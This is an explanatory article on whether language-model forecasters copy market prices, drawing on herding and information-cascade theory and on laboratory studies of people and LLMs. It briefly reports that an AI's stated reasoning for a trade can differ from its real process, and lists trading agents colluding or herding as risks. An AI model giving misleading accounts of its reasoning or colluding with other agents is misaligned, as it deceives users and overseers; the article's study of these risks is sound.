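# Copying the market: do language models used for forecasting inherit the failures of herding?

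## What copying the market means, and why it matters for AI forecasts

An analyst at a pension fund asks a large language model with web access how likely the US Federal Reserve is to cut interest rates at its next meeting. The model finds a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The contract for a rate cut is trading at 70 cents on the dollar. The model answers 70% and adds three paragraphs about inflation and jobs.

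The analyst now knows the market's number, which is useful, though she could have looked it up herself. She does not know whether the three paragraphs had anything to do with the answer. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reasoning a language model states for a trade can differ from the process behind it, and the same doubt applies here. If she had already seen the price, she has learned almost nothing, though she may well believe she has learned a lot. Suppose she started at even odds and the price moved her to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. If she then counts the price again by treating the model's answer as independent evidence of the same strength, her odds become 49 to 9, or about 84%.

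A good track record would not show whether a system copies the market either. Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that AI systems do no better and no worse than the market at forecasting interest rate decisions. A system that only repeated the market would get exactly that result, but a system that worked everything out for itself might get it too.

Finance researchers have long studied this kind of copying. Investors watch prices and one another, and a group of copiers can settle on a shared mistake even when its members together have the evidence to avoid it. Language models have renewed interest in the subject because they now produce forecasts cheaply and in large numbers, often with access to a market price.

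### Reading a price as a probability

The rate-cut contract pays $1 if the Fed cuts and nothing if it does not. If the chance of a cut is 70%, the contract is worth 70 cents on average. A trader who believes the chance is 80% expects to gain 10 cents on each contract she buys at 70 cents, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Someone who believes the chance is 60% sells. The price settles where buying and selling balance, so it reflects many people's beliefs, weighted by the money they put behind them.

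Whether the number deserves to be taken literally depends on calibration: of all the contracts that trade at 70 cents, about 70% should pay out. On the whole they do. *The knowability of the future*, a study of about one million resolved contracts on four platforms, found market-implied probabilities highly calibrated. The average hides some large exceptions, however. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket and fitted a correction for each subject and each distance from the deadline:

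logit(true frequency) = *a* + *b* × logit(price), where logit(*x*) = log(*x* / (1 − *x*))

When *a* is close to zero, the correction amounts to raising the odds to the power *b*. On Kalshi, political contracts in their last week (but more than two days out) have a *b* of 1.83, so a price of 70 cents means a chance of roughly 83%. Financial contracts, which include those on interest rates, have a *b* of 1.07 over the same stretch, so the analyst's 70 cents means 71%. Weather contracts in their final hour have a *b* of 0.69, so a price of 70 cents overstates the chance, which is about 64%. A model that copies these prices also copies their distortions.

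Prices can also reflect more than information. In Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*, Harvard epidemiologist Bill Hanage suggests that anxiety about pandemics may drive some of the betting on a virus that poses an extremely low risk to the US public, according to official forecasts.

### Why an average is worth copying, and what the copy costs

A *consensus* is the prevailing forecast of a group, such as a market price, the median of a crowd's guesses, or the average of analysts' estimates. It tends to be accurate because individual errors cancel, but how much they cancel depends on how independent they are. Suppose 25 forecasters are each typically off by 20 points, some too high and some too low. If their errors are independent, their average is typically off by 20/√25 = 4 points. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of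 0.5, the average is typically off by about 14 points, and adding another thousand such forecasters hardly helps.

An analyst who drops her own estimate and adopts a good average therefore cuts her error from 20 points to 4. This is a large improvement for her, and few forecasters do better than the number they could have copied. ForecastBench is an ongoing benchmark in which AI systems and people forecast events that have not happened yet. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, counted 442 entries there that scored worse than the market price and, after a correction for the number of statistical tests, none that scored better.

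A forecaster who copies the group's average gives the group no new information. If 25 people give estimates and a 26th reports their average, the average does not change. Anything only she knew is left out, yet the forecast now appears to rest on 26 opinions. The same thing happens unnoticed in a market, because a person who agrees with the price has no reason to trade and so does not move it.

Adding more forecasters can even make an average worse. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments between professional forecasters and AI forecasting programs, or bots. A bot team scores zero if it matches the professionals and below zero if it does worse. Metaculus found that in spring 2026 the best single bot scored −4.51, while teams of the best two to ten bots scored around −2. Scores declined beyond ten bots, as weaker ones joined. The pattern was starker in the summer tournament. Wilson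 (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports −0.26 for the top ten bots together and −12.08 for all 274.

### Five ways to arrive at the same answer

The pension fund analyst's 70% could have come about in several ways, and the differences matter for everything that follows.

*Market imitation* is the rule of thumb of predicting or choosing whatever the market as a whole has just done or currently implies. Someone who opens a market's page about the Fed, sees a price of 70 cents and types 70% into her memo is imitating the market. So is a trader who buys today because the price rose yesterday. Neither needs to know anything else about the Fed.

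*Herding* means following the majority's choice in disregard of one's own information, so it requires having some. Suppose an analyst has spent the week calling lenders, and what she heard makes her doubt that an interest rate cut is coming. That is a *private signal*, which is imperfect evidence that only one participant sees. At the morning meeting four colleagues bet on a cut, and she ignores what she heard and bets on one too. If she had weighed the calls against her colleagues' views and moved part of the way toward them, that would have been ordinary learning. The opposite mistake is a *contrarian choice*, which means acting against the majority in disregard of one's own information. She would make it if her calls pointed to a cut and she bet against one because everyone else was betting on it.

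An *information cascade* is a state that a sequence of choices reaches when each person's choice no longer depends on their private information, so later choices reveal nothing new. Suppose the colleagues speak in turn and the first few say "cut". From then on, the analyst would say "cut" whatever the lenders had told her, and so would the person after her. Someone who hears ten people say "cut" may have the evidence of only two or three. Each of the ten can still be acting sensibly, and the theory of cascades was developed to explain why.

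In *spurious herding*, people make similar choices because they have similar information or use similar methods, without copying each other. An analyst in another city, who has never heard of the first analyst, reads the same inflation release, applies the same textbook rule and also gets 70%. If the release contains a mistake, both will miss in the same direction. Mistakes that several forecasters make on the same questions and in the same direction are called *correlated errors*, and from the outside they look just like the result of copying.

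*Anchoring* is subtler than any of these. It means staying close to a number one has seen, whether or not it deserves that weight. The analyst would have said 45% on her own, but she sees the 70% first, thinks hard for an hour and writes 62%. She hasn't copied the price, and her reasoning may look careful, but a misprinted price of 20% would have pulled her estimate down instead. One can detect anchoring by changing the number and checking whether the answer moves with it.

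### Scoring a forecast

Most of the research on AI forecasting measures accuracy with the *Brier score*: the squared difference between a probability forecast and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over questions. Lower is better. For the analyst's 70%:

- The Fed cuts: (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09
- The Fed does not cut: (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49

If the true chance is 70% and she says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% would worsen it to 0.25. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger note in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that a forecaster who says 50% every time also scores 0.25.

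A Brier score depends only on the forecast probability and the outcome, so a forecaster who copies the market price gets the market's score. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the company Vaticinus Research, gives this as its main objection to ranking models by Brier score. Bastani and colleagues found a real case, in which one of the leading models on ForecastBench had mostly repeated the prices in its prompt.

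### How people use language models to forecast at the end of 2026

In the simplest setup, a model answers from its training alone. Such models score slightly below ordinary people on ForecastBench, whose index gives 100 for perfect forecasts and 50 for answering 50-50 to every question. Harford reports that general-purpose models score just over 61, ordinary people 62.8, and superforecasters, people with a record of exceptional accuracy, 68.9. The best specialised AI systems score 68.8.

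Specialised systems differ from bare models largely in the software around the model, beginning with search. Metaculus entered 65 of its own bots in its spring tournament, using different models but the same prompt. The prompt supplies a summary of recent news and has the model write down the time remaining, the outcome if nothing changes, and one scenario each for No and Yes before giving a probability. The strongest Metaculus bot got its news from a service called AskNews, as did the tournament's winner, GreeneiBot2, and the best open-source entry, nostreambot, although different people built them. The three bots may therefore have used many of the same articles, even though none had access to the others' answers.

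Some bots also look at markets. Metaculus surveyed bot makers from the spring tournament and found that bots tended to score higher if they checked similar questions or prediction markets (a correlation of 0.34 across 41 bots). The correlation was not statistically significant after correcting for the 33 features tested, so it is at most a hint that checking helps.

Builders also combine several forecasts into an *ensemble*. Nostreambot takes the median forecast of several leading models, including xAI's Grok, whose forecasts correlate only weakly with the rest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a system from the company Cassi AI that breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for each, and filters the results for relevance and date. The system then collects forecasts from several models and passes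 their reasoning to another model, which produces the final number. In July 2026, the institute found that Cassi's system and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison because the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and the AI systems have kept improving since. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair, and the institute lists the same weakness among its caveats. The objection does not apply to Metaculus, where people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. In summer 2026, ten professionals there finished 0.26 points ahead of the top ten bots, a gap that Wilson reports as far from significant (p = 0.935), though four of the professionals ranked above every individual bot.

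The systems are accurate enough that people have good reason to use them as advisers. Alexander (2026) observes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and prediction markets cover only a small sample of questions of general interest. An AI forecaster can answer almost any question immediately. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment recommends combining superforecasters with AI. Harford worries that people who only read the AI's number miss much of a forecast's value, which comes from the work of making it.

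Finally, some models act on their forecasts. Trading agents read market data, write investment theses, decide how much to buy and place orders, in some cases with real money. Early agents paired a single model with a memory. The survey by Ren and colleagues describes later designs that imitate a trading firm, where models take the roles of analyst, researcher, trader and risk manager and debate before they act. The risks the survey sets out for supervisors include such agents herding, colluding or failing together.

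### Four situations to keep apart

These uses put a model in quite different positions, and agreement with the crowd means something different in each.

1. *The model has private information and sees a price.* A trading agent receives a clue that no other participant has, and it also sees what the others' trades have done to the price. An experimenter who knows how strong the clue is can work out what the agent should do, and can therefore identify herding directly.
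2. *The model sees a consensus.* Its prompt contains a market price, a crowd median or an average of analysts' estimates, and it has no special information of its own. Market imitation and anchoring are the dangers.
3. *The model sees other models' answers.* This happens in debates, votes and multi-stage pipelines, and it is where a cascade could form among machines.
4. *The model sees none of these, and still agrees with other models.* Copying during the task cannot explain the agreement, which leaves spurious herding.

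Web search makes them harder to tell apart. The pension fund analyst's model found a price even though she had never shown it one. Bastani and colleagues foresee the same problem for ForecastBench, where a capable model could look up the relevant market without being told to, so that the benchmark would test retrieval instead of independent forecasting. Metaculus guards against one version of this by hiding the professionals' forecasts from the bots until the comparison is over.

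## Experiments in which people copy the market's last move

In the simplest form of market imitation, a person sees that a price has just gone up and predicts that it will go up again, without needing to see what other people do. In *Market Imitation and Win-Stay Lose-Shift Strategies Emerge as Unintended Patterns*, Gutiérrez-Roig, Segura and colleagues (2016) found people doing this at a board game fair in Barcelona.

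Visitors played a game called Mr. Banks on an iPad. The screen showed the daily price chart of a stock index, and players had up to 30 seconds to guess whether the index would rise or fall the next day. The charts used real data from the Spanish, German and US markets between 2006 and 2009, but players did not know which market or period they were seeing. Everyone started with 1,000 virtual coins, and each guess increased a player's total by 5% if it was right or reduced it by 5% if it was wrong.

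The chart came with optional 5-day and 30-day averages, and players could also open four other screens:

- the previous day's prices over the course of the day
- arrows for the market's rises and falls over the last 30 days
- arrows for nine other indices over the last three days
- an expert's prediction of the next move, which was right 60% of the time, though players did not know this

In some versions of the game, the researchers cut the time to 10 seconds or closed some of the screens. They analysed 18,436 guesses by 283 people, leaving out one version in which they had warned players of a trend. Supervisors kept the players from talking to each other, so nobody could copy anyone else's guess.

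Only 22% of the participants had ever invested in the stock market, and 84 participants were under 15. They guessed quickly, with a median of 3.4 seconds per guess, and were right 53.6% of the time.

### Two rules that give the same guess

The researchers didn't tell the players to follow any rule, but inferred two from their behavior: market imitation and *win-stay lose-shift*, which means keeping a guess that worked and changing one that failed. Win-stay lose-shift sounds quite different from imitation because it depends on the player's own record rather than the market's direction. The table lists every possible case.

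| Market's last move | Player's last guess | Result | Next guess under market imitation | Next guess under win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Correct | Up | Up (stay) |
| Up | Down | Wrong | Up | Up (shift) |
| Down | Down | Correct | Down | Down (stay) |
| Down | Up | Wrong | Down | Down (shift) |

When there are only two options, market imitation and win-stay lose-shift always produce the same guess. A correct guess matches the market's last move, so staying repeats that move. A wrong guess is the opposite of that move, so shifting also arrives at it. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, a study of similar guessing tasks, likewise treats win-stay lose-shift as a tendency to choose the previous outcome. The rules would differ if there were a third option, such as the market ending the day flat. If a player guessed "up" and the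 market ended flat, market imitation would have her guess "flat" next, whereas win-stay lose-shift would only require her to drop "up".

Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues found that players guessed "up" 60.6% of the time overall, but 71.4% after a rise and 46.9% after a fall. Players repeated their own last guess 56.1% of the time overall, but 68.2% after a correct guess and 42.1% after a wrong one. Overall, 63.4% of guesses matched the market's last move. A player who ignored the last move but guessed "up" as often as these players did would have matched it about 51% of the time, so optimism alone cannot explain the pattern.

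The effect is real but weak. The researchers also measured it as *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One bit would fully determine an up-or-down guess. The market's last move supplied 0.045 bits about the next guess, and the win-stay lose-shift version of the calculation gave 0.050.

The researchers conclude that market imitation was the dominant rule, because the market's direction predicted the next guess better than the player's success did. This conclusion is shaky because both rules always call for the same guess, so a player's guesses cannot reveal whether she was thinking about the market or about her own last result. The data can only show that players followed the rules more faithfully after some events than after others. They did so more after rises than after falls, but people who simply like to say "up" would also produce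 that pattern.

### What changed the pattern, and whether it paid

Players imitated less when they took longer to decide. They also imitated less when they opened one extra screen, but when they opened two or more, they imitated about as much as when they opened none. Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues suggest that several pieces of information may conflict, leaving players to fall back on intuition.

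However, players chose how long to think and what to open, so these comparisons do not show that haste or ignorance causes imitation. A bored player, for example, may both hurry and imitate. When the researchers imposed limits, the patterns did not change significantly. That test was mild, since a 10-second limit hardly matters to people who make three quarters of their guesses in about six seconds or less.

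The drop was clearer with expert advice. After opening the expert's screen, players followed the rules 58.2% of the time, against 63.4% overall. (The paper's abstract wrongly lists expert advice among the things that reinforce the rules.) Players who consulted the expert took the advice 69% of the time, which the researchers call an overreaction because the expert was right only 60% of the time. But 69% is too low for players who knew the expert's record and had no better information, since they should have taken the advice every time.

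The market repeated its last move in 53.6% of rounds, so there was a little momentum to exploit. Several simple strategies can be scored against the same data:

- Flipping a coin: 50% correct
- Always repeating the market's last move: 53.6%
- The players' actual guesses: 53.6%
- Always guessing "up": 56.0%
- Always taking the expert's advice: about 60%

The figure for "up" comes from the paper's count of 10,382 rises in 18,525 rounds. That is 56.0%, although the paper prints 53.3% beside the count. The differences in accuracy have a modest effect on how many coins a player ends up with. Over 25 rounds, a player who starts with 1,000 coins would typically finish with about 1,060 if right 53.6% of the time, and about 1,245 if right 60% of the time.

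Players would therefore have done exactly as well by always copying the market's last move, which takes no effort, as they did by looking at the information and thinking. Opening more screens did not raise their success rate. Copying the last move was a reasonable shortcut in this game, but it drew players away from the expert, the only available source that was clearly better.

### Copying a trader instead of a price

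A price movement sums up what everyone in the market did, without showing who did it or why. Some trading platforms, such as eToro, let users choose a particular investor and have that investor's trades copied automatically in their own accounts. In *Copy Trading*, Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2018) recreated this in a laboratory to find out how it affects people's appetite for risk.

They recruited 176 students in Heidelberg and first had each choose one of four lotteries to measure their risk tolerance. Each student then chose one of four assets, A to D, which all started at a price of 100, and could sell it at any point over 40 periods. Asset A's price never changed. Asset B rose 5% or fell 4% each period, with equal odds, and asset C was somewhat riskier. Asset D rose 10% or fell 3%, but also had a 4% chance each period of crashing to 50 and staying there.

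Asset D is a bad choice for anyone who dislikes risk. It has about a 20% chance (0.96⁴⁰) of getting through all 40 periods without a crash. Someone who held it to the end would receive about 118 on average, less than the 122 from the much safer B. Judging by their lottery choices, only 3 of the 176 students should have wanted it.

All the students knew these odds, and they could run as many simulations of the assets as they liked. They made the investment decision twice, and the experiment varied what they saw before the second round:

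- 80 students saw nothing new.
- 48 students saw a list of what those 80 had chosen and earned in their first round, with the highest earners at the top.
- 48 students saw the same list with a "copy" button next to each name. Pressing it gave them whatever that person had earned in the second round.

In the second round, 32.5% of the students who saw nothing new chose asset D, compared with 47.9% of those who saw the list and 65% of those who could also copy. The 65% includes students who copied someone who had held D in the first round. Seventeen students copied someone, and twelve of them chose the top earner. The students who had chosen the safer lotteries were, if anything, more likely to copy.

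A ranking by profit makes this mistake easy to make. Asset D produces a few big winners and many losers, so its winners fill the top of the list and its losers appear further down. Of the students who could copy, 29% never looked past the top five names.

However, part of the gap between the groups already existed in the first round. The choices listed in Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer's *Online Appendix to "Copy trading"* (2019), combined with the overall totals, imply that 15% of the first group chose D in that round, compared with 23% of the group that would later see the list and 31% of the group that would later be able to copy. Between rounds, D's share grew by about 17, 25 and 33 percentage points respectively. The groups stay in the same order, but by this measure the list and the button together added about 16 points, half of what the second-round figures suggest.

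The group with the copy button earned the most on average because the top earner, whom the copiers followed, switched to asset B in the second round and did well with it. The students had chosen to copy this person because of a gamble on asset D, so their good result had nothing to do with their judgment. Apesteguia and colleagues rightly decline to count it as evidence in favour of copying.

Copying is also very concentrated on real platforms. Apesteguia and colleagues collected data from four of them in May 2018 and found that the most popular 5% of copied traders accounted for 61% to 93% of all copying relationships. Thousands of accounts can therefore hold the same positions because of one person's decision.

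### Seeing trends in charts

People extrapolate even from charts that they know to be random. In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Bao, Corgnet and colleagues (2022) showed 81 students in Singapore lines that were equally likely to move up or down at each step, and told them so. The students then priced a bet that paid 100 points if the next move was up, which was always worth 50 points. When a line had changed direction fewer than three times, their prices were biased toward the trend continuing by about 5 points on average, and by 15 points when the line had never changed direction. The bias disappeared when a line had reversed more than four times. These results broadly match what Bloomfield and Hales found with 38 American business students in 2002.

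The same students also forecast real share prices 30 days ahead from one-year price charts. They got the direction right in 9.87 of 20 cases on average, no better than guessing. Those who chased trends in the coin-flip charts were no more likely to do so with shares, which suggests that the habit depends more on the chart than on the person.

Outside the laboratory, extrapolation can do worse than chance. Forcerank was a website where people ranked ten stocks by their expected performance over the following week. *Extrapolative beliefs in the cross section* found that users favoured stocks that had recently risen, and Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*. The most recent week's returns influenced the rankings most, but the returns on these stocks tended to reverse from one week to the next.

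Chen and colleagues then entered GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in 1,283 of the same contests, giving it 12 weeks of returns without the companies' names. It also put the most weight on recent returns, whether it received numbers or pictures of price charts, and the stocks it ranked higher tended to do worse. The researchers tried asking for step-by-step reasoning and warning it about behavioural biases, but even their most effective prompt, which had the model first reflect on research about extrapolation, reduced the problem by only about 30%. In newer work, the trading agents in *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) also expect recent rises to continue, and the model in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) puts too much weight on the latest return.

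People may do this partly because they misunderstand how prices absorb news. In *Mental Models of the Stock Market*, Andre, Schirmer and Wohlfart (2024) asked people how a company's future returns would be affected by good news that was already old. Academic experts considered the news irrelevant, since the price should already reflect it. Households and finance professionals often expected it to lead to higher returns.

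People also seem to fall back on extrapolation when they have nothing better. Andries, Bianchi and colleagues (2025), in *Return Predictability, Expectations, and Investment*, gave participants an asset's past returns and a signal that helped predict the next return only in some rounds. Participants extrapolated from past returns when they thought the signal was useless, but the same people used it sensibly and stopped extrapolating when they thought it was informative. The drop in imitation among the Barcelona players who opened the expert's screen fits this pattern well.

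### Following a trend without herding

A rising price reflects other people's purchases, so someone who follows it may be following a majority, but this is herding only if they had private evidence against the trend. A Barcelona player who said "up" after a rise had usually seen only public market data, so had no private evidence to disregard. The Heidelberg students had none either, because they all knew the same odds. The coin-flip charts were random, so no evidence could have predicted their next move.

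Some Forcerank users may well have known something about a company and ranked it by its recent returns anyway. The website recorded only their rankings, so the data can't show whether a user ignored a worrying conversation with a supplier or never had one. Distinguishing these cases requires a laboratory experiment in which the researchers give participants the private signals.

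## How herding starts, and when prices prevent it

Abhijit Banerjee published one version of the theory behind such experiments in 1992, and Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published another the same year. Both versions showed that people who reason correctly can still ignore what they know and copy a mistake.

### How two choices start a cascade

Suppose the rate cut in our earlier contract has a 50% chance of happening. Traders act one after another. Each gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees what earlier traders chose but not their signals, and then buys or sells one contract. For now, the price stays at 50 cents no matter how many people buy, so a trader should buy if she thinks a cut is more likely than not, and otherwise sell.

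The first trader has only her own signal, so she follows it, and everyone watching can tell what it was. If the second trader's signal agrees with her choice, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel and he is back at even odds. Assuming that indifferent traders follow their own signals, his choice reveals his signal too.

Suppose the first two traders both bought. If the third trader's signal also points to a cut, she buys. If it points the other way, she has two signals for a cut and one against. Her signal cancels one of the other two, which leaves her with the equivalent of one favourable signal and a 70% chance of a cut, so she still buys.

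The fourth trader knows that the third would have bought whatever her own signal was, so her purchase tells him nothing. He is in the same position she was and also buys, as does everyone after him. This is an information cascade, and even after a hundred people have joined it, it reflects only the first two traders' signals. If those two had made opposite choices, their signals would have cancelled out and the third trader would have followed her own.

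The chance that the cascade goes the wrong way follows directly. The first two signals are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the remaining 42% of cases they conflict and the process starts again. The chance of a wrong cascade is therefore

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 16%

Wu, Poojary and Berry (2025), in *Observational Learning with a Budget*, use a more general formula and get the same 0.84 chance of a correct cascade. A cascade has begun after two traders in 58% of cases and after ten in almost 99%.

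Joining a cascade helps each trader, because she is right 84% of the time instead of the 70% she could manage alone. But the group does worse than it would by sharing information. If 25 traders showed each other their signals and went with the majority, they would be right about 98% of the time. In a cascade, the 25th trader is still right only 84% of the time, because almost everyone before her copied others instead of using their own signals.

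Cascades are fragile for the same reason. If a newspaper published one more signal of the same quality, pointing against a cut, the lead would fall from two signals to one and the next trader would follow her own signal.

The argument also depends on traders having only two options. If they announced probabilities instead, the third trader would say 93% with a favourable signal and 70% with an unfavourable one. Everyone could then work out which signal she had, so no cascade would form. A cascade also wouldn't last if some traders received signals strong enough to outweigh any crowd. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a group eventually learns the truth if there is no limit to how strong its members' signals can be.

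Better information can even make a correct cascade less likely. Suppose the signals' accuracy rises from 70% to 71% when no cut is coming, but stays at 70% when one is. False signals of a cut are now slightly rarer, so a signal for a cut is slightly stronger evidence than a signal against one. A second trader who has seen a purchase but holds a signal against a cut now leans toward a cut instead of being indifferent. He buys, so a single purchase is enough to start a cascade. By the formulas of Wu and colleagues, the chance of a correct cascade drops from 84% to about 75%.

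### What changes when the price moves

The price has stayed at 50 cents so far, but in a real market it would move as people traded. In 1998, Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky added a *market maker*, a dealer who quotes a price and trades with anyone who accepts it. The market maker sets the price equal to the contract's expected value given all previous trades. *Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets* (Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider, 2004) sets out a simple version of the model.

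The first purchase reveals a favourable signal, so the price rises from 50 to 70 cents. The second raises it to 84.5 cents, because 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.845. The third trader then compares the price with her own estimate:

- With a favourable signal, she values the contract at 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027), or 92.7 cents, so she buys.
- With an unfavourable signal, she values it at 70 cents, so she sells.

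With an unfavourable signal she still thinks a cut is likely and values the contract at 70 cents, as she did when the price was fixed. She would have bought at 50 cents, but at 84.5 cents she sells. The price already reflects everything the earlier trades revealed, so she can expect to profit only from her own signal. Her order therefore reveals that signal, the price adjusts, and the next trader is in the same position. The same reasoning holds at any price between 0 and $1, so a cascade never forms.

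Later trades can now correct a bad start. If no cut is coming but the first two traders receive wrong signals, the price still reaches 84.5 cents. But every later trader has a 70% chance of receiving a correct signal and selling, so the price tends to fall back toward zero. Past prices don't help predict the next move, because the market maker's best forecast of the next price is always the current one. A player who repeated the market's last move, as many did in Barcelona, would therefore gain nothing here.

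### When herding pays again

All this assumes that the market maker learns as much from past trades as the traders do. Avery and Zemsky also showed what happens when this assumption fails, and *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) describes a version with specific numbers.

An asset is normally worth 50. There is a 15% chance that something has happened to change this, in which case it is worth either 0 or 100. If something has happened, 95% of traders receive a signal that is right 70% of the time, and the rest trade at random. If nothing has happened, everyone trades at random, buying, selling or abstaining with equal probability. A trader who receives a signal therefore knows that there is news, but the market maker has to allow for the possibility that the orders are random.

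After two purchases, a market maker who updates correctly on these numbers raises the price only to 60.3. An informed trader gives the same purchases much more weight, because she knows they probably came from people with signals. She values the asset at 92.3 if her own signal is good and at 68.6 if it is bad. Both figures are above the price, so she follows the earlier buyers whatever her signal. With a bad signal, she expects to gain 8.3 by buying and to lose 8.3 by selling.

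This kind of herding ends by itself. A run of purchases is unlikely if everyone is trading at random, so the market maker grows more confident that there is news and keeps raising the price. Eventually the price is so high that a bad signal is again a reason to sell. *When Herding and Contrarianism Foster Market Efficiency* (Park and Sgroi, 2008) points out that prices hardly move during such an episode, which is one reason economists did not think this kind of herding explained financial crises.

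Herding can also start in another way, but only if there are more than two possible outcomes. Park and Sgroi (2016), in *Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets*, use the example of a financial firm whose main competitor has gone bankrupt. Suppose the firm's shares will be worth 125 if it gains customers, 75 if it turns out to have made the same mistakes, and 100 if it is unaffected. If the three outcomes are equally likely, the price starts at 100.

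A trader learns that the bankruptcy probably matters, but not much about whether it raises or lowers the value of the shares. Suppose, for illustration, that she would receive this signal 50% of the time if the true value were 75, 20% of the time if it were 100 and 40% of the time if it were 125. At the start she values the shares at 97.7, below the market price, and would sell. Then other people buy until the chances implied by the market for the three values are 4%, 36% and 60%, which makes the price 114. The bad outcome is now very unlikely, so evidence that the bankruptcy matters has become evidence for the good outcome. She values the shares at 116.6 and buys.

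Park and Sgroi call this herding because she switches from selling to buying as the price rises. This is a weaker sense of the word, since she still uses her signal and would have no reason to buy without it. A trader whose signal points to the middle value does the opposite, selling when the price has risen a long way and buying when it has fallen a long way. Park and Sgroi call this rational contrarianism.

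### What people did with private signals

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published the first experimental test in 1997. People guessed in turn, and there was no moving price. According to Park and Sgroi, herding occurred at about 73% of the level the theory predicts.

The first tests with a moving price followed a few years later. In *Herd Behavior in a Laboratory Financial Market* (2005), Cipriani and Guarino had students trade in groups of 12 with signals that were right 70% of the time. A fixed rule set the price in some sessions and two of the participants set it in others, but the results did not differ significantly.

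Drehmann and colleagues ran a much larger version on a German website in 2002. About 6,400 people chose between two assets. One would pay 10 tickets in a lottery with cash prizes of up to €1,000, and the other would pay nothing. Each participant received a tip from an imaginary investment banker and knew how reliable it was. The participants were unusually well educated, with 13% holding a doctorate and another 30% working on one. The researchers also recruited 267 management consultants, who behaved much like everyone else.

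Park and Sgroi recruited 230 people at universities in Toronto, Cambridge and Warwick and recorded 1,347 trades in an asset worth 75, 100 or 125. Some received a clearly good or bad signal, which they should always have followed. Others received the more ambiguous kind just described. A quarter of the traders were computers that bought and sold at random.

The table covers only the situations in which, in theory, everyone should follow their signal.

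| Experiment | Followed their signal | Did not trade | Traded against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cipriani and Guarino, students | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Drehmann and colleagues, signals right 66% of the time | 59% | 24% | 17% |
| The same, without the option to abstain | 68% | – | 32% |
| Park and Sgroi, clearly good or bad signals | 81% | 7% | 12% |

The figures for Cipriani and Guarino's students come from Drehmann and colleagues. Park and Sgroi give a higher figure for the same experiment, reporting that 73% of decisions were in line with the theory.

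Many people failed to use their signals, but rarely because they were following the crowd. Drehmann and colleagues tested whether a run of identical choices made the next person more likely to join in, and found no effect in three of four comparisons and a small one in the fourth. The usual mistake was to go against the crowd. In one set of markets, people with a good signal bought about 85% of the time when the price was low but about half the time when it was high. In Park and Sgroi's data, people with clearly good or bad signals went against both their signal and the crowd 53 times, and joined the crowd against their signal 34 times.

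Contrarian choices limited how far prices moved. Drehmann and colleagues compared each market's final price with the price that would have resulted if everyone had followed their own signal. Even when participants could not abstain, the two prices were within 20% of each other in only a quarter of the groups, and the actual prices were usually less extreme.

Doubts about other people's judgment cannot fully explain why some people bet against the market. A high price may reflect others' mistakes, and people who bet against both their own signal and an extreme price made money on average when they could not abstain. They lost money when abstaining was possible. In some markets, everyone could see all the earlier signals and the price was based on those signals instead of people's choices, so nobody had to trust anyone else's judgment. Even there, only 65% of choices followed the chooser's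 own signal. Drehmann and colleagues conclude that people have trouble processing the evidence even when they can see all of it. Physicists followed the theory most closely and earned the least, while psychologists followed it least closely and earned the most.

### Finance professionals

It is hard to tell from a single choice whether a trader ignored her signal. If she buys after a good signal, she may have used it, or she may have been going to buy anyway. Cipriani and Guarino (2008), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, solved this problem in an experiment with finance professionals. Hansen and Lee repeated the experiment with language models and describe the design in detail.

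The 32 participants worked for financial institutions in London and traded in groups of eight. Before each trade, everyone still waiting to trade stated what they would do if their signal were good and if it were bad. A computer then picked one of them, drew a signal and carried out the matching choice. Anyone who gave the same order for both signals was visibly ignoring their own information.

Every group traded under two sets of rules. Under the first, the market maker treated every trader as informed, so nobody should have herded. Under the second, there was only a 15% chance of news, as in the example above, so herding could be profitable.

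| Orders for the two possible signals | Everyone is informed | News is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Buy if good, sell if bad | 45.7% | 50.9% |
| Follow one signal, abstain on the other | 19.6% | 20.1% |
| Same trade for both signals | 19.0% | 12.0% |
| Abstain on both | 12.3% | 16.5% |
| Sell if good, buy if bad | 3.4% | about 0.5% |

Under the first set of rules, most of the people who placed the same trade for both signals traded against the crowd. Under the second, Cipriani and Guarino found that contrarian trading disappeared and herding became more common, though still much less common than it should have been. The professionals therefore adjusted in the right direction but missed most of the profit from herding. Park and Sgroi report that 23% of the herding predicted by the theory occurred.

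They also often abstained from trading. A trader who can profit from her signal gives up money by abstaining. Cipriani and Guarino observe in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* that abstaining also makes it harder for the price to reflect what people know.

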